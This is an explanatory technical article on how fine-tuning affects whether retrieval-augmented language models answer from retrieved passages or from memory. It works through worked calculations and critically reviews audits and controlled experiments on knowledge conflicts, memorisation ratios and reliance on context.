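# Memorisation and generalisation in fine-tuned retrieval-augmented language models, and when retrieval-aware fine-tuning helps

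## Two sources of an answer, and what fine-tuning changes

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. The model can then draw on both these passages and what its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have stored from earlier text. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, changes how much the model relies on each source. A company that wants a model to answer from its own manuals has to decide whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. That depends largely on what will change after training: the questions, the manuals, the subject or the quality of the search.

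### How a RAG system answers a question

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed a vector for each, a list of numbers chosen so that a question and the chunks that answer it lie close together. For every question the retriever, the component that searches, computed a matching vector and fetched the nearest chunks. The reader, a language model named BART, then generated an answer from the question and the passages. In one version of the system the reader made a separate prediction for each passage, and the system added these up with more weight on the passages that the retriever scored higher:

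p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the fetched passages.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same steps in current systems, though these now put all the passages into one prompt by default, and in "agentic" systems the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Developers also tend to use a finished general-purpose model as the reader without changing its weights, whereas Lewis and colleagues trained theirs on questions with passages attached. Retrieval appeals to these developers because a model's stored knowledge stops growing when training ends and doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news.

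A model's parametric knowledge, or "memory" for short, is what it can state from its weights alone, without being given a passage. Answering is called open-book when the model is given passages and closed-book when it is not. Tang and colleagues point out that a correct open-book answer may come from the passage or from the model's memory. Lewis and colleagues found cases of the latter on Natural Questions, a standard test built from real search queries, where their model still gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it.

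### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In fine-tuning, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the answer in a training example, nudges the weights so that this answer becomes a little more probable, and moves on to the next example. With plain question-answer pairs, the quantity it tries to reduce is

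−log p(answer | question)

Retrieval-aware fine-tuning, in which the training examples also contain retrieved passages, reduces

−log p(answer | question, passages)

The extra term gives the model a second way to make the right answer more probable. For example, the question "Who is the President of Peru?" doesn't reveal the name, so training on question-answer pairs can make the name more probable only by storing it in the weights. If the prompt also includes a passage that names the president, the model can learn to copy the name from the passage, which is a habit that helps on the next example, where the stored name is no use. The model can still memorise the name, especially when training repeats the same examples several times.

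Fine-tuning without retrieved passages can leave a model poor at using them. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama 2 model tuned on question-answer pairs. On questions about HuggingFace's programming interfaces, it scored 61% without passages in the prompt and 43% with them, though passages helped the same kind of model on medical questions. Developers can also continue training on the raw documents, without questions. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compares this method with question-answer training and with RAG.

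Even question-answer training has several effects at once, which *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures with separate groups of questions. Accuracy on training questions whose facts the model already had shows only that it has learned the task format, while accuracy on those whose facts it lacked shows that it has stored new facts. A drop in accuracy on known facts held out of the training shows forgetting, to which the paper attributes the false answers that often follow fine-tuning. Because all these effects occur in the same weights, training that improves answers about one set of documents can make the model lose facts it had before.

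A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. Context reliance is how often the model gives the passage's answer in these conflicts. Fine-tuning on examples that include passages can raise or lower this rate, and a test in which the passages are always right will not show whether the model relies on them too much.

### Memorisation, and when it is useful

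Memorisation here means storing answers or document content from training in the weights, so that the model can repeat them without reading a passage. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites two other definitions, one based on whether outputs resemble particular training examples and another, from privacy research, based on how much the model would change if one example were missing from the training set. For RAG, the practical question is narrower: whether the model is answering from its weights. Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025) study this in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* through correct answers given when retrieval failed.

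Memorisation can inflate test scores. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that about a third of the test questions in Natural Questions had a near-duplicate in the training set. A closed-book BART model, fine-tuned on question-answer pairs alone, got 67.6% of those repeated questions right, but only 0.8% of the questions whose answers never occurred in training. The RAG model, built on the same BART, scored 70.7% and 24.8%. The comparison shows that the closed-book model had learned little beyond its training answers, but it cannot separate the effect of training with passages from the advantage of having them at test time, because RAG had both.

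The amount a model can store is also limited. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) defines a model's capacity as the most information its weights can hold about any dataset. Once a model reaches that limit, training on more data does not increase the total it stores. Retrieval can still help with documents the model was trained on. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and found that retrieving text the models had already seen gave most of the gain of retrieving unseen text.

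Memorisation is not a fault in itself. A model that has memorised the capital of France does not need to search for it, because the answer does not change. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested GPT-3 on questions about entities of varying popularity. Parametric knowledge was at least as accurate as retrieval for the most popular entities, but retrieval was clearly more accurate for the obscure ones. For 10% of all questions, adding a retrieved passage turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the passage contained the answer in only 14% of those cases.

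Memory is also useful when retrieval fails, provided that the system lets the model use it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that answered "San Francisco 49ers" when asked, without passages, which team Colin Kaepernick played for. When given retrieved passages that didn't answer the question, it replied "Not enough information". Given true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Its instructions told it to answer only from the context, so the result reflects the prompt more than any inability to recall. The operator of a legal or medical service may want this behaviour, but it leaves good parametric knowledge unused.

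### Four kinds of generalisation

Generalisation means staying accurate when something differs from training, so the term is not very useful unless we specify what differs. Four changes matter for a fine-tuned RAG system.

The mildest case is new questions about the same documents. The facts have not changed, so content stored in the weights can help, but it is often tied to the form in which the model learned it. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" may fail on "Who is A's son?", although models readily answer such reversed questions when the statement is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports this contrast and a partial remedy. Adding inferences drawn from the training statements to the training data can close the gap, but it takes more computation.

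When documents are updated, the answer stored in a model's weights may be out of date. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. Their model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly when its index held the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders when the index was replaced with the 2018 version, without retraining. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was 12% or less. The answers therefore depended mainly on the retrieved passages, which is what an operator needs when documents change.

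Stored facts lose most of their usefulness in a new domain. If a team fine-tunes a model on software manuals and then uses it on medical articles, the model's skill at finding an answer in a passage can carry over. Habits that suited only the manuals, such as a typical answer length, may also carry over and make its answers worse.

The last change is worse or misleading retrieval. The search may return distractors, which do not help answer the question, or misleading passages, which support a wrong answer. It may also return no answer passage, meaning one that supports the right answer. The model should then answer from memory if its memory is correct, and otherwise decline to answer.

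Updated documents and misleading passages both contradict what the model's weights hold. The model should answer from an updated document but ignore a misleading passage in favour of its memory, yet the two prompts can look exactly alike. Training that simply increases reliance on context will improve results on updated documents and worsen them on misleading passages, and training that reduces this reliance will do the reverse. The model can improve on both only through source selection, which means deciding for each question which source to follow, using any available clues, such as a date, a publisher or the model's own confidence.

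### Memory against passage: a worked example

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. Its memory alone gives the right answer to 60, and the retrieved passage supports the right answer to 70. The errors are independent, so the passage is equally likely to support the right answer whether or not memory is right. Both are then right on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the questions, and the other cases are calculated the same way. The last column repeats the calculation for a model whose memory is right on only 50 questions.

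| Memory | Passage | What gives the right answer | Questions (memory right on 60) | Questions (memory right on 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Either source | 42 | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | Memory only | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Passage only | 28 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Neither | 12 | 15 |

A model that always uses memory scores 60, and one that always follows the passage scores 70. Perfect source selection scores 42 + 18 + 28 = 88. Real models fall somewhere in between. A model that picks the right source in a fraction c of the 46 cases where exactly one is right scores 42 + 46c, which exceeds 70 only when c is above 28/46, or about 61%. Choosing between the sources at random scores 65, which is worse than always following the passage.

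When memory drops to 50, the ceiling falls only from 88 to 85, because passages make up for 7 of the 10 lost answers. The score for always following the passage stays at 70, so testing a passage-following model would not reveal the forgetting. But selection is now harder to justify, because c must exceed 35/50, or 70%.

A single c does not show the trade-off between the two kinds of conflict. Let a be the share of memory-only cases that the model gets right and b the share of passage-only cases, so that the score is 42 + 18a + 28b. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports both rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning (training that rewards right answers) with passages always in the prompt gave a = 46.5% and b = 72.2%. A method that also rewarded the model for relying on its memory when it was correct raised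 a to 79.6% and lowered b to 69.1%. In the worked example, that would raise the score from about 71 to 76. Counting only these two kinds of case, the second method would lower the score only if passage-only cases outnumbered memory-only ones by more than ten to one, which could happen with a good search engine over documents the model has never seen.

The arithmetic makes assumptions that do not hold in real systems. The most doubtful is that memory and retrieval succeed independently, since famous subjects are easy both to remember and to find. In the GPT-3 results from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the top passage contained the answer to about 63% of the questions that the model could answer alone and about 31% of the rest. If the two sources were independent, at least one would have supplied the answer to about 62% of the questions, but the actual figure was about 54%. Because the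 sources tend to fail on the same questions, choosing between them can correct fewer errors.

The example also assumes that the reader extracts the answer whenever the passage contains it. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave small models passages containing the answer, and the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed closed-book. This figure probably understates the model's ability, because Pandey chose passages by matching the answer's wording, which does not guarantee that they support the answer, and marked by exact match. Looser marking raised the result to about 21%. Even so, a weak reader can answer wrongly when given the right passage, and better reading is one possible benefit of retrieval-aware fine-tuning.

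Two smaller simplifications are the assumptions that the model always answers correctly when both sources are right and never does when both are wrong. The Qwen model trained to hold on to its memory answered correctly in 95.2% and 22.6% of those cases, respectively. The scoring also treats an abstention as an error, which is too severe where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

These proportions vary between systems. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 questions through Google Search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reader. The model's memory and the retrieved passages conflicted on 19.2% of the questions, far fewer than the 46% in the example, and the answer from memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts. At these rates, a model that always followed the passages would wrongly answer about 9% of all questions that it could have answered correctly from memory. Choosing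 a source for each question would be more accurate if the choice was right in more than 52.6% of the conflicts.

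## Audits of trained models: how much of the answer comes from memory

When a trained model answers correctly with a retrieved passage in its prompt, it may have used the passage or its memory. To find out which, researchers change the prompt and compare the answers. Some put a false answer into the passage, while others supply irrelevant passages or none at all. Researchers don't need access to the weights, so they can audit commercial models as well as open ones. The weakness of these audits is that a model can answer correctly without the right passage for reasons other than memory, including a lucky guess.

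### Changing the answer in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created knowledge conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. The passage originally said that the country declared war on Germany, and they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", so a model that still answers "Germany" cannot have taken that answer from the altered passage.

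The test uses only questions that the model answers correctly from the original passage, so that ordinary reading failures do not count. The researchers then calculate

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions in 100, the substituted answer to 50 and something else to 30, its ratio is 20/70, or about 29%.

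Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. They then replaced the answer in each passage with a different one and measured how often T5 gave the original answer, as a share of the times it gave either the original or the replacement. This ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in training, but only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. T5 had learned many facts before fine-tuning, but it rarely gave those in place of the passage's answer. The memorised answers it gave instead seem to have come mainly from the fine-tuning data.

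Larger models answered from memory more often. For questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from under 15% in a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. The ratio also rose at the largest sizes for questions with new answers.

Longpre and colleagues also found that the worse the passages a model was trained on, the more often it ignored the passage it was given at test time. They fine-tuned some models on the top search result and others on lower-ranked results, then tested them all on passages that contained an answer. When a training passage lacks the answer, the model has to memorise or guess it, much as it does when trained on question-answer pairs. Training on passages that contained the answer kept the memorisation ratio very low, and adding altered passages to the training set had a similar effect.

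A low ratio does not show that a model answers accurately from the passage, because the ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute. There were many of these. The researchers examined 40 and found that about half were made up and did not appear in the passage, while a fifth were variants of the original or substitute answer that exact matching had missed. They also tested a model that could only copy a span of text from the passage. Its ratio was close to zero, which its design almost guarantees, yet it gave neither answer to at least 15% of the questions, all of which it had answered correctly before the substitution.

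A high ratio is not always a fault. When Longpre and colleagues made a passage absurd by replacing a date or number with a name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Some ordinary substitutions were also poor. In a hand check, the researchers identified the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, against 91% of the originals.

### Right answers from the wrong images

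Carragher and colleagues studied what happened when the search fetched the wrong sources, without altering the sources. They tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on the WebQA benchmark. Each question comes with candidate sources, labelled to show which ones support the answer. The researchers used questions that need one or two images and whose answer is yes or no, a colour, a number or a shape.

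Their first measure is the unsupported correctness rate:

P(correct answer | retrieval failed)

When GPT-4o chose its own sources, it found none of the right ones for 401 questions but still answered 104 of them (26%) correctly. When it found the right sources, its accuracy was 59%.

The other measure, the parametric proxy rate, compares the worst possible search with the best:

accuracy with random distractors / accuracy with the right sources

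A rate near 1 means the right images made little difference to the model's accuracy. Carragher and colleagues interpret this as reliance on parametric knowledge.

They compared four models. GPT-4o and one copy of Qwen2, an open model, received no extra training, while a second copy of Qwen2 was fine-tuned on WebQA. The fourth, MH-VoLTA, is a much smaller model of about 100 million parameters, which they trained on WebQA for 80 passes through the data. It picks its answers from a fixed list rather than writing them.

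Carragher and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models rely more on memorisation. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2's unsupported correctness rate with random distractors from 0.260 to 0.449, and its parametric proxy rate from 0.53 to 0.77. Parametric proxy rates across all models ranged from 0.32 for GPT-4o to 0.82 for MH-VoLTA.

The published version, *Quantifying Memorization and Parametric Response Rates in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Carragher, Jha and colleagues, 2025), adopts the term "parametric response rates". It also adds a comparison with questions about text. The rates were consistently higher for image questions, by 15–25%.

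### Memory or guesswork?

The drop in sensitivity to the images is real, but memorisation is only one possible explanation. Carragher and colleagues calculated both measures on WebQA's validation set, whose questions were held back from training. The models could therefore have memorised the answers during fine-tuning only where training questions covered the same facts. They could much more easily have learned what a typical WebQA answer looks like.

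A model could get many of these questions right by guessing, because 7,320 of the 11,833 (62%) have a yes or no answer, by the researchers' count. A model that answered those at random and got everything else wrong would score 0.31 with random images. That is higher than the scores of untuned Qwen2 (0.260) and GPT-4o (0.174), assuming that the validation set has a similar mix. The two untuned models probably declined to answer many questions when the images were irrelevant, or gave replies that the marking scheme did not accept. Fine-tuning may have raised Qwen2's score partly by teaching it to always give an answer. MH-VoLTA always gives one because it must pick from its list.

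Learned answer frequencies could add more. Suppose "yes" is correct for 60% of the yes/no questions, and the most common colour, number or shape is correct for 30% of the others. These two percentages are invented for illustration, but a model that always gave the most common answer would then score

0.62 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.30 ≈ 0.49

The model scores higher than the fine-tuned Qwen2 (0.449) without looking at any images or knowing any facts about their subjects. Matching MH-VoLTA's 0.595 would take success rates of about 70% on yes/no questions and 43% on the rest, which would probably require clues from the wording of the questions or some real knowledge.

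Guessing also inflates the parametric proxy rate. Let g be the probability that a model guesses correctly, and let r be the share of questions for which it can read the answer from the right images. If it guesses whenever it cannot read the answer, then

accuracy with random distractors = g

accuracy with the right sources = r + (1 − r)g

With r = 0.4 and g = 0.10, the two accuracies are 0.10 and 0.46, so the proxy rate is 0.22. If g rises to 0.45, the accuracies become 0.45 and 0.67, and the proxy rate triples to 0.67, even though the model reads the images as often as before and has still memorised no facts.

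The same equations give a rough estimate of r for the four real models. With random distractors, retrieval always fails, so the unsupported correctness rate equals the accuracy. Dividing that rate by the proxy rate gives the accuracy with the right sources.

| Model | Accuracy, random distractors | Proxy rate | Accuracy, right sources (calculated) | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untuned | 0.174 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
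| Qwen2, untuned | 0.260 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | 0.449 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| MH-VoLTA, fine-tuned | 0.595 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

On this estimate, MH-VoLTA used the images about as well as untuned Qwen2, despite a far higher proxy rate. Fine-tuning Qwen2, however, lowered r from 0.31 to 0.24, so it may have somewhat weakened the model's use of images. The calculation assumes that easily guessed questions are no easier to read, and it does not distinguish guesses from stored facts among the answers counted under g. Training a model on the questions alone, with blank images, would help to separate the two.

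Some retrievals were also counted as failures even though they returned usable evidence. Carragher and colleagues found that the unsupported correctness rate tended to rise as retrieval improved, the opposite of what one would expect if it measured memory. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.174 with random distractors to 0.420 with the best retriever, though its weights were the same in both tests. The researchers explain that many sources labelled as distractors contain enough evidence to answer the question, and a good retriever is more likely to fetch them. If 20% of failed retrievals contained such evidence and a model read it correctly 60% of the time, that alone would raise its unsupported correctness rate by as much as 12 percentage points.

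This makes the random-distractor figures more trustworthy, though even they may include some mislabelled sources. It also weakens the researchers' claim that fine-tuning affected Qwen2's rate much more than the choice of retriever did. Fine-tuning added 0.189 to the rate with random distractors, but switching the untuned model from random distractors to the best retriever added almost as much, 0.178. With the best retriever, fine-tuning added only 0.083.

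Models did not need high scores on these measures to be highly accurate. On WebQA's separate test set, with the same retriever for all, untuned Qwen2 scored 52%, fine-tuned Qwen2 70% and untuned GPT-4o 73%. GPT-4o reached 77% when it chose its own sources. The models ranked differently on the validation set, where MH-VoLTA scored 71% and GPT-4o 56%, and Carragher and colleagues give no test-set score for MH-VoLTA. GPT-4o's test result is evidence that a model can do well on this benchmark without relying heavily on memory. It does not show that fine-tuning Qwen2 was a mistake, because GPT-4o is a much more capable model than the others and Qwen2 gained 18 points from fine-tuning.

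### How much of the benefit is copying

An audit can also examine how a model gains from retrieval. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* for RETRO, a language model that looks up similar text as it writes. RETRO's developers had argued that it could generalise by combining retrieved text with knowledge stored in its weights. As evidence, they noted that retrieval still helped when the new text shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved text.

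Norlund and colleagues rebuilt a version with 425 million parameters and measured its loss, the average of −log p(next token), with and without retrieval. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, by 42% on GitHub code, and by only 3% on Wikipedia.

They then sorted the tokens by how much of the preceding text also appeared in the retrieved passages. When a token and the four before it appeared there in the same order, the loss was 6% of the loss for tokens that did not appear there at all. Repeated phrases may be easier to predict even without retrieval, so comparing results with retrieval on and off is more informative. Almost all the improvement from retrieval came from overlapping tokens, even when the overlap was very short. On tokens with no overlap, retrieval made the predictions slightly worse on balance.

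RETRO's gains therefore came mainly from copying. Copying is enough for many factual questions, where the answer is a name or number in the passage, but it helps less when the answer requires a conclusion that no passage states. The experiment used a small model and about 2.5% as much data as the original, so larger versions might combine their sources better. The baseline, a model with retrieval switched off, had also been trained with retrieval. This probably did not make it unfairly weak, because RETRO's developers had found almost no difference between such a model and one trained without retrieval.

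### When passages displace correct memory

In two audits from 2026, researchers tested newer models without giving them any retrieval-aware fine-tuning. They were concerned that a model might know the right answer but stop giving it after reading the passages, which is the reverse of Longpre and colleagues' concern.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, tested models on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model, answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave the models three passages per question, mixing Wikipedia extracts with misleading text that contradicted the right answer, with instructions to choose the most reliable information if the passages disagreed. The study counted how many of the questions each model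 had first answered correctly it no longer answered correctly with the passages.

| Misleading passages (of three) | Correct answers lost, GPT-4o | Correct answers lost, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

With three misleading passages, both models lost more than half of the answers they had known. But they also lost around 40% with no misleading passages, so misinformation explains only part of the loss. GPT-4o lost 28 answers with no misleading passages and 42 with three. Llama's apparent recovery between two and three misleading passages is a difference of one question.

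The losses with clean passages are harder to explain. Yigit-Sert selected these passages by automatic search and suggests that some were noisy or incomplete. On questions about misconceptions, a passage may also describe the false belief without clearly rejecting it. Random variation could explain a small part of the loss, because the audit included only questions the model had answered correctly once, and the model might have missed some of them on a second closed-book attempt. The measure also counts any answer that fails to state the correct fact, even if the model did not repeat the passage's claim, so it does not directly measure context reliance.

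Even so, the results do not simply extend the trend in T5, where larger models answered from memory more often. GPT-4o was the larger model here and still gave up many correct answers. The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that developers train current models to follow instructions, and a RAG prompt instructs them to use the passages. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned T5 on retrieved passages that often lacked the answer, which encouraged it to rely less on them. If a model already follows its passages this readily, training it to rely on them more would help little, and better source selection would help more.

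Instructions had a strong effect in *In RAG We Trust?*, which tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B instructed to answer only from the context. The model got 77.6% of answers right with clean retrieved passages and 83.7% with no passages. It answered eight questions correctly without passages but not with them, including the one about Colin Kaepernick. In all eight cases, the search had missed the relevant text.

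The six-point gap amounts to only nine runs out of 147, and those 147 runs covered just 37 distinct questions. The closed-book prompt also necessarily had different instructions. Most of the questions were about famous subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower, and this favours answering from memory.

The same audit also tested the model on passages that were tampered with after retrieval. Among questions that the model answered correctly from clean passages, it failed on 36% when one passage contained an altered fact, 54% when two did and 72% when all three did. It failed on 0.4% in a control where the passages stayed unchanged. An earlier version of the study had mistakenly included an altered passage in its clean baseline, which this control corrected.

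When the model failed to give the right answer, it usually did not repeat the false one. The altered detail appeared in 11% of all answers when one passage was altered, 24% when two were and 15% when three were, though the automatic check could miss some cases. The share of answers in which the model said it lacked enough information rose from 35% to 63%. More than half of the answers that repeated a false detail also included such a statement, so an operator could not treat the statement as proof that the model had rejected the altered text.

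## Controlled experiments: training with and without passages

The models in an audit often differ in size, training data and other ways, so a difference in their results could have many causes. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by training copies of one model on the same questions and answers and changing only the passages. In two such studies from 2026, training with passages made models better at answering from good passages and worse at answering without any. It is harder to tell whether they became worse without passages because they lost knowledge, failed to gain it or stopped using it.

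### The same examples, with and without a passage

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two copies each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same 29,000 instructions and answers. For one copy of each model, they also inserted a passage just before the part of the answer that it supported. In an example from the study's first version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), the instruction is to give a fact about recycling, the answer is that Europe recycled 3.67 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2018, and the passage contains the same figure.

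Lee and colleagues then tested both copies with passages in the prompt, on 11 sets of questions.

| Model | Average score, trained without passages | Average score, trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 |

The copy trained with passages scored lower than the copy trained without them in five of the 33 comparisons. The gap was 9.6 points on T-REx and 1.3 on SWDE for Llama 2, 1.8 on Natural Questions for Llama 3.1, and 5.8 on HotpotQA and 2.2 on SQuAD for Qwen. No test had a lower score for more than one model, so these results give no evidence that training with passages consistently hurts performance on a particular kind of question.

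Some of the largest gains, from 11.6 to 21.0 points, came on NQ Conflict, where the passage contains a false answer that is marked as correct. A higher score there means the model relies more on the passage, which is not always an improvement. Without this test, the average gains would be 4.8, 3.0 and 5.7 points, so better reading of ordinary passages accounts for most of the benefit. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on two larger models, Qwen 2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and training with passages raised the average by about 5 points in each. They trained these models with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

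Measurements inside Llama 3.1 fit this account. A language model uses attention to weigh the earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. The most heavily weighted token was in the passage for 23.6% of the words generated by the copy trained without passages, and for 60.6% of those generated by the copy trained with them. Lee and colleagues also compared each copy's internal states with and without a passage in the prompt. The average similarity was 0.83 for the copy trained without passages and 0.55 for the copy trained with them, so adding a passage changed processing far more in the copy trained with passages. Neither measurement proves that a given answer came from the passage. Part of the difference may also come from familiarity with the format, since only one copy had seen passages in that position during training.

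This behaviour carried over to images. Lee and colleagues gave both copies of each model identical further training on images, and the copies first trained with text passages then made fewer unsupported claims on most measures. On LLaVA-Wild, a test in which GPT-4 marks image descriptions and answers, the Llama 3.1 copy trained with passages scored 74.2 and the copy trained without them scored 55.7 when the marking penalised invented details.

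The benefit depended partly on whether the model also had to predict the words of the passage. Lee and colleagues normally calculated the loss only on the answer. When they also calculated it on the passage, Llama 3.1's open-book average fell from 61.5 to 55.9, while its closed-book accuracy stayed the same or improved. They suggest that a model has to store a passage's content to predict its words, whereas a model trained only on the answer can learn to read the passage. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the figures in the paper's first version average 59.2 for the same setting.

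Results also varied with how familiar the facts were. In the first version, training on passages with ordinary facts gave an open-book average of 59.2, compared with 53.6 for passages rewritten to contradict what the model knew and 49.1 for passages about invented entities. One might expect the opposite, since a model has to read the passage when the facts are new or false and it can't answer from memory. The 59.2 matches the Llama 2 result above. If the other two figures also come from Llama 2, training on contradictory passages was barely better than training without passages (52.9), and training on invented entities was worse. However, the invented material came from a different dataset, so its style may partly explain the lower score.

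The benefit also shrank as Lee and colleagues put more passages in the prompt, up to 20. They suspect that a model trained to rely closely on its passages is more easily misled when many of them are distractors.

### Changing how many of the passages help

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, kept the number of passages the same and changed how many were useful. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology from the MMLU-Pro test. Each training question came with eight passages, each a single sentence written by Google's Gemini. None, four or all eight came from the question's own subject and supported the right answer, and the rest came from another subject. They also trained a copy of each model on the questions alone.

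The researchers tested the models on held-out questions, giving them eight supporting sentences, no sentences, or eight sentences that pointed to a particular wrong answer. These are the results for law with the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | No documents in the test | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 25.1% | 65.0% | 14.2% |
| Questions only | 41.0% | 65.6% | 21.9% |
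| 0 of 8 documents useful | 38.8% | 68.3% | 23.0% |
| 4 of 8 useful | 31.1% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| 8 of 8 useful | 29.0% | 83.1% | 4.9% |

The models in the last three rows all trained on eight documents per question, so prompt length cannot explain the differences. When all eight documents were useful rather than none, accuracy with supporting documents was 14.8 points higher, but accuracy without documents was 9.8 points lower and accuracy with misleading documents was 18.1 points lower.

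Whether this is a good trade depends on the search engine. Suppose it returns supporting documents for a share s of the questions and misleading ones for the rest. The model trained on eight useful documents then beats the model trained on questions alone when

83.1s + 4.9(1 − s) > 65.6s + 21.9(1 − s)

This holds when s is above about 49%. Most search engines would easily exceed that threshold, since eight passages that all support the same wrong answer are rare outside a deliberate attack. But the 12-point loss without documents matters more if the search often returns nothing useful.

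Larger models gained less. Averaged over the four subjects, training on eight useful documents raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy with supporting documents from 60.7% before fine-tuning to 73.8%. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 85.4% to 89.8%, because it already used the documents well. Its accuracy fell from 36.9% to 28.5% with misleading documents and from 63.5% to 58.4% without documents. For a model this capable, the training was worthwhile only if the documents were nearly always present and correct.

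Both studies found that training with passages makes models rely more on context. Lee and colleagues count a model as right when it accepts a false passage on NQ Conflict, whereas Uzunoglu and colleagues count accepting a false passage as wrong and call the resulting dependence "context addiction".

The models were not trained on relevant passages that contradicted the target answer. Lee and colleagues kept only examples with relevant passages. When they replaced facts in the passages with false ones, they changed the answers to match, so copying from the passage was still correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues wrote misleading documents for every question but used them only in the tests. The steep losses with misleading documents are therefore evidence about training on reliable passages, and training that includes wrong ones could give different results. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied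 more on memory after training on poor search results.

Adding irrelevant documents did not have that effect here. When trained with four useful documents out of eight, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 22.2% on misleading documents, almost the same as with eight useful ones (22.3%) and well below the untuned model (34.6%). Four supporting sentences were evidently enough for the model to find the answer in nearly every training example, so it had to learn which sentences were relevant but not which were true.

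### Less knowledge gained, or old knowledge lost?

If a model has lower closed-book accuracy after training with passages, it may have learned less from its training examples, lost facts it had before, or kept those facts but stopped producing them. Lee and colleagues compared their two tuned copies with each other and did not show the untuned model's closed-book score, so their main comparison cannot distinguish learning less from losing facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues did include untuned models. Their closed-book averages over the four subjects are below.

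| Qwen3 model | Untuned | Trained on questions only | Trained with 8 useful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23.4% | 32.3% | 23.2% |
| 1.7B | 39.7% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| 4B | 50.0% | 55.8% | 49.1% |
| 8B | 57.9% | 57.6% | 55.9% |
| 14B | 63.5% | 64.1% | 58.4% |

The 0.6B and 4B models trained with documents scored about the same as before training. They fell behind the models trained on questions alone mainly because those models improved. Training with documents lowered the 14B model's score by 5.1 points, while training on questions alone barely changed it. By subject, models trained with documents did worse than untuned ones in 13 of 20 cases, the same in two and better in five, four of which were in law.

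Some of the decline is unrelated to documents, since training on questions alone also lowered the closed-book accuracy of the four larger models in economics. Comparing models trained with no useful documents to models trained with eight is cleaner, because only the usefulness of the documents differed. Closed-book accuracy fell by 1.7 to 6.3 points, and the trend was statistically significant for every size except 8B.

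These scores measure storage only indirectly, because none of the test questions appeared in training. A model trained on questions alone could improve by learning the answer format or general knowledge of the subject, without storing any of the facts needed to answer the test questions.

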